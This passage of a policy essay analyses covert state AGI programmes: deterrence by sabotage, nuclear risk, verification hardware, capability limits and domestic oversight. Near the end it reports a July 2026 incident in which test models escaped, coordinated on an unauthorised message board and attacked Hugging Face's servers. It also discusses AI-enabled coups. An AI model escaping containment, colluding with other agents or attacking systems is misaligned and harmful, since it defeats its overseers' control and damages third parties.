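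The original proposal recommends covert sabotage partly because training runs are unpredictable, so the victim may not realise that anybody interfered. But if A blames a failed run on a software bug, it learns nothing about B's willingness to attack and will try again. In a tense month, A could also easily mistake a series of ordinary failures for an attack. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on about 16,000 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or roughly one every three hours.

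### Deterring a project that rivals cannot see

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium partly because each side would fear that the other was working in secret and would continue its own work. Secrecy also weakens their own proposal, since a state cannot sabotage a project it does not know about.

Suppose that success would bring A a gain of 1, and that losing the project to sabotage would cost it 0.5. If $x$ is the chance that B stops the project, A should not start if

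$$(1-x) - 0.5x < 0,$$

which means that $x$ must exceed two thirds. B has to find the project in time and then sabotage it successfully. If B finds 80% of projects that A makes no effort to hide, and its sabotage works 90% of the time, $x$ is 0.72 and A is better off not starting. If careful concealment lowers the chance of detection to 40%, $x$ falls to 0.36 and A goes ahead. The threat of sabotage therefore also gives A a reason to hide the project. Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, but the evidence discussed earlier supports this only for sites above roughly 10 megawatts whose owners are not hiding them.

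Many secret programmes would not need a hidden building. If A's intelligence agency uses a company's internal model, the data centre may be listed on the company's website. B can find it but does not know who is using the model or for what, and it needs to know this to decide whether to attack. An attack would also cut off ordinary customers, some of them perhaps in B.

MAIM's supporters and RAND's researchers disagree about whether states should protect their data centres. The RAND study that Clark quotes recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that an attacker can't stop progress by destroying a few sites. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for a more resilient AI industry. Hendrycks and colleagues instead want states to agree not to fortify large data centres. They compare this to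 the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable.

Both positions follow from the calculations above. If hardening lowers the chance that B's attack works from 0.6 to 0.25, the attack saves only 0.09 instead of 0.216, and B holds back. But hardening also lowers $x$, so A has less to fear from starting a dangerous project. Whether hardening is the better choice depends on whether mistaken attacks or undeterred projects are the bigger danger. If B often acts on weak evidence, as Debs and Monteiro's theory suggests it might, hardening seems better.

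### Links to nuclear forces

A preventive attack on an AI programme is most dangerous if it leads to nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the United States or China would take that risk. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a programme, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a government would be most likely to take that risk again if its rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. An AI race could also make war more likely to result from a crisis over Taiwan, which supplies many of the world's advanced chips.

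AI could make such a crisis harder to control even if nobody attacks a data centre. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to speed up the automation of warfare, leaving leaders less time to decide. A weaker state that is losing ground might let a machine order a nuclear launch. One precedent is the Soviet "dead hand" system, which could have launched missiles after an attack had killed the leadership.

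Hidden cyberattacks are the closest parallel to a covert AI programme. If state A has secretly broken into the systems that state B uses to command its forces, B may enter a confrontation without knowing about the breach. A expects B to back down, but B believes its forces are intact and sees no reason to. Both may then go to war expecting to win. If B instead discovers the breach during the crisis, it may fear losing its nuclear forces and feel pressure to use them first.

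AI probably could not disarm a nuclear power. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that even AGI could not guarantee a disarming first strike. Such a strike would be extremely complex and impossible to rehearse in the real world, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* likewise says that even superintelligence would probably struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. It adds that a rival would probably have time to notice and respond if AI took months or years to reach that level, though an unexpected breakthrough in algorithms could take the rival by surprise.

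These arguments should lower B's estimate of what it would lose if A succeeded, but B's decision depends on what its leaders believe. In the same volume, Karl Mueller argues that fear of a disarming strike could cause a preventive attack even if such a strike is technically impossible. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when states are unsure of one another's capabilities, and suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage answers that speed is dangerous because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety. A covert programme raises both concerns because it can move quickly while leaving rivals uncertain.

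### What players did in simulation games

Researchers cannot observe a real AGI crisis, so they have asked people to act one out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually formed four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies. In each turn, teams chose policies and research projects, some of them secret, without knowing what the others had chosen. A facilitator decided the results, often with dice.

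Most groups had 8 to 12 players. They came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and student societies. Five sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be unusually interested in AI risk. At least 39 of the 43 sessions included people working in or training for AI development or governance.

Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events across all the games. Hacking was often decisive late in a game, because a team that was behind in research but ahead in hacking could steal the leader's work in the last turn. Teams doing secret research often won or lost depending on whether they could hack others or defend themselves. Hacking seldom gave one side such an overwhelming advantage that the game ended early.

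In "quite a few" games, the side losing the race attacked to stop the leader from finishing, and in a few games somebody used nuclear weapons. In about a third of the most recent games, competition for chips was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan. Agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly were rare, and at least one party usually broke them in secret. Building up hacking power seemed more destabilising than building up ordinary military forces. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest this may be because a government can build up hacking power in private.

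The paper on the game mostly gives frequencies in words, so an assessor can't calculate how often theft or secret state action decided the outcome. The three facilitators helped design the game and wrote the paper, and they had filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Even exact counts would not give real-world probabilities. The rules made hacking powerful, and advantages in military or hacking power could count towards victory. Players also knew the game would end that afternoon, whereas a president who attacks China has to live with the result.

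In later exercises, RAND looked more closely at how officials might respond to news of a rival's programme. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario in which American intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has crossed a threshold it calls AGI and asks the government for help. Participants who thought the first state to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response. Those who worried more about the safety of the technology were more willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

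Participants also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would bring a durable advantage. They had been told that a programme existed but did not know how large the loss in B's calculation would be. The RAND exercise and the earlier games both suggest ways a crisis could go wrong. They are most useful for finding questions that a government can't yet answer, and are little help in estimating how likely war is.

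### Assuming that the rival sees the same lead

The usual mistake is to assume that the rival shares one's own estimate of the lead. Suppose that A knows its secret system is good at reading diplomatic messages but not much else, and would cost B only 0.1. Even if B were certain that the system existed, an attack would save B only

$$1 \times 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.06,$$

which is less than the cost of 0.1. A's officials conclude that B has no reason to attack. But B has never tested the system. It has seen a large purchase of chips and a dozen researchers disappear from public view, and it estimates a 90% probability of a programme that would cost it 0.4. By B's calculation an attack would save 0.216. Neither side has made an error in arithmetic.

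A's planners should therefore repeat the calculation using only what B can see, and allow for B's worst plausible interpretation of it. B's planners should do the same with what A can see when they judge whether A might attack to protect its lead, because A may think the lead is about to end even if B doesn't expect to catch up for a year.

Saddam Hussein seems to have made this mistake before the invasion of Iraq. In *The Achilles Trap* (2024), which draws on Iraqi records and recordings, Steve Coll found that Saddam assumed the CIA already knew he had no nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so he saw little point in proving it.

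## Choosing what to disclose, verify and oversee

Saddam might have been safer if he had corrected his enemies' exaggerated fears. Whether State A would be safer depends on what B already believes. In the attack calculation, B multiplies its belief in the programme, $b$, by the loss it expects and the chance that an attack works. If A proves exactly what it has, $b$ rises to 1 and the true loss replaces the suspected one. Disclosure therefore makes an attack less attractive only if

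$$L_{\text{true}} < b \times L_{\text{suspected}}.$$

In the last example, A's programme would have caused B a loss of 0.1, but B expected a loss of $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$, so A should want B to know the truth. But suppose B sees a 30% chance that A has a programme that would cause B a loss of 0.2, while A's real programme would cause a loss of 0.4. Proof of the real programme would raise the loss B expects to avoid by attacking from 0.036 to 0.24, well above the 0.1 it would lose by attacking. A then has a good reason not to disclose its programme, although B may become suspicious if other states with harmless programmes disclose theirs.

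### From full secrecy to inspection

Full secrecy gives A the longest window. It makes most sense when B could counter the capability within days, or when B's engineers would work much faster if they knew the capability was possible. But A gives up any deterrent effect and leaves B to guess what A can do.

A can instead tell a few allied governments in private. They can then repair their own networks, but more people know the secret. The United States and Britain agreed to pool their atomic research in 1943, and Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union, came to Los Alamos as a member of the British team.

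Private notice to a rival may achieve little. At Potsdam in July 1945, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies and showed little interest. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) regard private assurances as "cheap talk", because a government that means to break its word can give them just as easily. Patell and Guest still favour regular talks, partly because the government offering assurances can learn whether its rival is considering an attack.

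Public disclosure lets everybody repair a weakness, as with the encryption warning of December 2026, and lets voters debate how their government uses its advantage. But A cannot undo a disclosure. Instead, A could keep the capability and show that it won't abuse it, or let others check what it has.

If B fears that A has a secret lead, it can't make A disclose anything, but it can repair its own networks, tell A which actions it would treat as a threat, and offer access to its data centres in exchange for access to A's. The offer is worth more to A if A is also worried about B.

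### Why inspection may cost too much

Rivals would usually both save money by agreeing to arm less, but such agreements are rare. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman blame a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but what they see may help a rival attack it. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, in the arms competition between the world wars and in the Cold War. Iraq had some reason to worry, since American newspapers reported in January 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

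A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the trade-off can prevent a deal. Suppose that A would gain $G$ by cheating undetected and lose $F$ if inspectors caught it. A complies if the chance of detection, $d$, satisfies

$$d > \frac{G}{G+F}.$$

If $G$ and $F$ are both 0.3, inspectors must catch more than half of all cheating to deter A. Suppose A loses $0.4d$ from the secrets that inspection exposes and gains 0.15 from the agreement. Inspection good enough to deter A would then make it lose at least 0.2, so A would refuse to sign. A method that exposed half as much would reduce the loss to about 0.1, and A would accept. A heavier penalty would also help. If $F$ were 0.6 and A believed B would impose the penalty, a detection rate just above a third would be enough, and A would lose about 0.13.

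The trade-off is probably harsher for AI than for missiles. Counting missiles reveals little about how to build one, but B's engineers could learn how A got ahead from the records of a training run. B could also use a list of A's data centres to choose targets. The 1972 US-Soviet agreement on missile launchers avoided much of this difficulty because satellites could count launchers without anyone entering a base. Satellites can also count very large data centres, but they can't show what the chips inside are doing.

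### What hardware could check, and what nobody has built

Some proposed checks would reveal very little. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes one in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. This protects A's methods, but the auditor could not tell a secret military model from ordinary work for customers.

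Belfield would combine such checks with an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Only states that the agency certified could import advanced chips. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of controlled nuclear equipment, so there are few suppliers to supervise. But a ban on imports would matter less to a state that already has a large stock of chips or can make its own.

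A more ambitious proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), would add a second processor to each AI chip, inside a casing that disables the device if someone tampers with it. The processor might, for example, confirm that the chip had not taken part in a training run above an agreed size, without revealing the training data or method. In the calculation above, this would reduce the harm from exposure without reducing the chance of detection.

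Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, write that before states could rely on these guarantees, they would have to agree on a design, oversee the factories, and keep a register of chip plants, chips and data centres. Existing commercial security chips would probably be inadequate, because their makers work in a hurry and plan for weaker attackers than a foreign intelligence agency, and buyers can't easily judge how secure the chips are.

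Even a secure design might not satisfy a suspicious government. Aarne and Petrie note past speculation that the NSA had planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards, one of them DES. They suggest that each bloc could make its own processor and that the device could lock itself if the two processors gave different results. They think the proposal could remain viable even if this raised the extra cost from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

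The factories would also need checking. Aarne and Petrie propose taking about one finished device in a thousand apart. If a state slips $n$ altered devices into production, the chance that at least one lands in the sample is

$$1 - 0.999^n,$$

or 63% for 1,000 devices and over 99% for 5,000. A secret training run would need at least that many, so the check is useful against one. It is nearly useless against theft, because a spy might need only one altered device to extract a model, and the sample would include that device one time in a thousand.

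Patell and Guest cite an estimate that flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) may still take several years to develop. Once available, the hardware could ease the trade-off where two states mainly want assurance about declared data centres. It would be much less useful to a state that fears an undeclared data centre, which could run on older chips outside the register.

### Why a promise about a secret programme is hard to believe

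A state might keep its capability and try to show that it will not abuse it. Patell and Guest call this restraint, and define it narrowly as not threatening a rival's survival even if AI made that easy. They write that the United States could sincerely want to reassure its rivals and still fail, for two reasons. The consequences that deter it from breaking a promise today may matter little once AI has made it far stronger. Its leaders may also be replaced, or change their minds when they see how much power they have.

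They consider four kinds of costly signal.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge | A dominant state may care little about its reputation |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Paying for research on making models obey rules | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continuing to fund that research | The same |
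| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Putting valuable assets in a third party's hands | The assets must be worth more than dominance |

A model in the paper's appendix shows why a penalty for breaking a pledge can restrain an aggressive state, while spending in advance does not. Suppose the state would gain $V$ by exploiting its advantage and lose $m$ by breaking its pledge. It keeps the pledge if $m \geq V$. If it has instead already spent $m$, it gets $V - m$ by exploiting the advantage and $-m$ by holding back. The difference is still $V$, so its incentive to exploit the advantage is unchanged. The spending also doesn't show that the state is peaceful, because an aggressive state has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid being attacked before its system is ready.

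Patell and Guest's model assumes that everyone would notice a broken pledge. For a secret system, let $p$ be the chance that the breach comes to light. The state then keeps its word only if

$$p \times m \geq V.$$

If $V$ is 1 and $m$ is 2, an open pledge holds, but a pledge about a hidden system holds only if the chance of exposure is at least one half. So the better A hides its programme, the more reason B has to distrust A's promises about it.

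Patell and Guest also consider guarantees that would remove the option of attack altogether, for instance by building models that refuse to help. B would have to believe that A's known systems could not or would not help with such an attack, and that A had no other highly capable systems. The possibility of a covert programme makes the second claim harder to establish, and B might accept it only if it could track large amounts of computing power throughout A's territory. A could also use a peaceful research model to invent a weapon that worked without AI.

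Among the ideas that fit current technology, Patell and Guest's most speculative is to keep American AI chips in a country over which Washington has little control. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Patell and Guest admit that the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like this today, and that an aggressive state might take the chips back by force.

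Smaller measures are more realistic. The Defense Department could bar AI-derived weapons from waived status, under which only a handful of people in Congress learn of a programme. Congress could insist on being consulted before any first strike, including one without soldiers. But B would learn something even from these measures, since a new rule about AI-derived weapons suggests that someone expects to have them.

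Partial reassurance may be enough to stop B from attacking, because B is unsure about A's intentions as well as its technology. In the case where B was ready to attack, it expected to lose 0.4 if A's programme succeeded, and would have held back if that loss were below about 0.19. If B loses only when A exploits its advantage, B should hold back once it thinks A is at least 54% likely to show restraint, which is far short of proof. A would only have to promise not to threaten B's survival, so it could keep that promise and still read B's diplomatic messages.

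### Limits on how capable AI may become

In late November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies restrain themselves together. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki suggested using a measure called perplexity to coordinate a slowdown. By then, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a report on AI speeding up AI research had alarmed many people in the industry. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on superintelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

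Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_N$ to the $N$ tokens that actually came next, its perplexity is

$$(p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_N)^{-1/N}.$$

A model that gave one token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8 has a perplexity of 4 on those two tokens. Lower perplexity is better. The measure is attractive partly because an inspector could calculate it on unpublished text without learning how the company trained the model.

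A limit on perplexity alone would be weak, because perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which is only part of what makes it capable. A developer could probably make a model score worse without making it less useful. The limit might also push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks.

An intelligence agency, for example, could take a model that complies with the limit and train it in this way to break into networks. The model might become much more dangerous without getting any better at predicting ordinary text. A limit would therefore also need tests of dangerous skills, which reveal more about a state's capabilities.

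Any limit also depends on knowing what companies and governments have not released. METR's tests of four companies' internal models in early 2026 are a start, but no government is publicly known to have let outsiders test its own secret models. If companies kept to a limit and a state did not, the state would have longer to use its lead. For example, open-weight developers might normally match the state's system in nine months, but take 18 if everyone had agreed to go at half speed. If the state needed four months of preparation before it could use the system, and nobody stole it, its usable lead would rise from five months to 14. The limit would therefore make a hidden programme more valuable just when other governments were relying on there being none.

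### Who can see a covert programme at home

American intelligence agencies must keep the congressional intelligence committees informed of their significant activities. In extraordinary circumstances, however, the president may give advance notice of a covert action only to the "Gang of Eight", made up of the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of both committees. Patell and Guest point out that the president can extend this restriction after 180 days. He can also give no prior notice, as long as he explains why "in a timely fashion", a phrase that Congress and the White House have long disputed. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress replace it with a fixed deadline.

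Legislators who are told about a secret programme may still be unable to judge it. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney about a secret NSA surveillance programme. He said he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and could not evaluate the programme because the secrecy rules stopped him consulting his staff. A member of Congress who had to judge alone whether a secret AI model was safe would be in much the same position.

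Judges can act only if somebody knows enough to sue. Anthropic knew the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk, and it sued. According to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*, a federal judge in California ruled that the label was retaliation for the company's public criticism and did not rest on a credible threat. A company that never learned why it had lost a contract could hardly have brought that case.

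### The lawsuit over the American testing framework

The voluntary framework for testing new models, which the White House completed in August 2026, has become the main test case for how much the American public may learn. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or who the "trusted partners" with early access were. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked for its release. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), argued that public debate would help the government keep its lead over China.

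The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The request covered the framework's text, participants, terms and legal authority, but not the classified tests and thresholds. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that excluded companies cannot know why officials left them out.

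The two sides agreed in September to narrow the request, but the government still produced nothing, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the reply of 30 October. The government had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld all of them. One was the seven-page framework, and another was a seven-page draft of an executive order, which the government cited as its record of the legal authority. The other 28 identified trusted partners to AI companies. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the government may withhold them.

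The government's case for withholding the partners' names is its strongest. A foreign intelligence service that knew which organisations had early access to the best hacking models could try to steal the models from the least careful one. The case for withholding the seven-page framework is weaker, because OpenAI, Google, Meta and others have discussed it at the White House, and a spy could try to get it from any of them. An official told reporters in August that the framework was not classified, but in October the government withheld it partly under an exemption for properly classified information. Either officials classified it between August and October, or one of the statements was wrong.

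An assessor can learn even from the refusal that officials were still clearing customers for early access 11 weeks after they had lifted the controls on Anthropic's models, because the government's list dates the messages about partners from 25 June to 17 September.

### Losing outside reviewers

Secrecy also keeps out people who might notice that a system is dangerous. Protect Democracy's complaint contrasts the framework with an accident at OpenAI in July 2026, when models in an internal test escaped and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At OpenAI's invitation, the research groups METR and Redwood Research studied about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and that some 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI and the outside researchers published their reports on 26 August, within about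 six weeks of the accident.

A covert programme that had the same accident would probably publish nothing. The victims might not know who had attacked them, and other developers would not learn which safeguards had failed. B might mistake the escaped system's actions for a deliberate attack by A.

Governments test models themselves. NIST says its agreements with developers let CAISI evaluate models before their public release. But outsiders learn from these tests only if someone publishes the results. In an August letter, Congressman Khanna objected that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on how Chinese models manipulate their answers (*Khanna letter to Commerce on CAISI*, 2026).

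A government can let in some reviewers without telling the public. Earlier, 500 people who each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing a secret in a year gave it a 61% chance of staying secret. With 20 more people, say ten safety researchers, five inspectors and five congressional staff, the figure becomes

$$0.999^{520} \approx 59\%.$$

The added risk of a leak is worth accepting if the reviewers find even one serious fault. It would be too high only if the reviewers were much more likely than the staff to leak information, or if the programme were so small that adding 20 people would double its size.

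### When a few officials have sole access

The same reviewers could also watch the people in charge. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that leaders have always needed help from people such as soldiers and officials to seize power, and that those people could refuse. If AI can do their jobs, that check becomes weaker. A few officials with sole access to the strongest system could use it to spy on opponents or plan a coup, and nobody else would have a system good enough to stop them.

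There is no public evidence that anyone has tried this with a secret model. Favouritism is a more immediate worry. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) objects that the executive branch can now choose which companies release their products and which customers get them. The California ruling for Anthropic supports the fear of retaliation in one case, but it concerned a public label, not the framework.

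An agency can take some precautions while giving up little secrecy. It can require two people from different offices to approve sensitive uses, keep logs that its own managers cannot delete, and give a second branch of government access to an equally good model. These measures will not help much if the president appoints and can dismiss everyone involved, so at least one overseer should answer to Congress or a court.

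### A checklist for choosing

A state can combine these choices. For example, it can keep a software flaw secret, tell an ally that it has a system for finding such flaws, and let cleared members of its legislature inspect both.

| Choice | Findings that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Full secrecy | B could counter the capability quickly, B underestimates it, and A's own citizens are not exposed to the same weakness |
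| Private notice to allies | Allies share the weakness and can repair it, and few extra people need to know |
| Private notice to a rival | B is close to acting on a mistaken belief, and A can offer evidence as well as assurances |
| Public disclosure | Others will soon find the same thing, many people need to make repairs, or B's fears are much worse than the truth |
| Demonstrated restraint | B doubts A's intentions more than its technology, and a broken promise would probably come to light |
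| Negotiated verification | Both sides mainly worry about declared sites, and inspectors can check them without learning A's methods |
| An agreed capability limit | Tests cover dangerous skills as well as perplexity, and states' own models fall under the limit |
| Wider oversight at home | The system could cause harm by accident, or a few officials control it, and cleared reviewers would add little to the risk of a leak |
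| Repairing networks and offering mutual inspection (for State B) | B suspects a lead but can't confirm it, and A has fears about B too |
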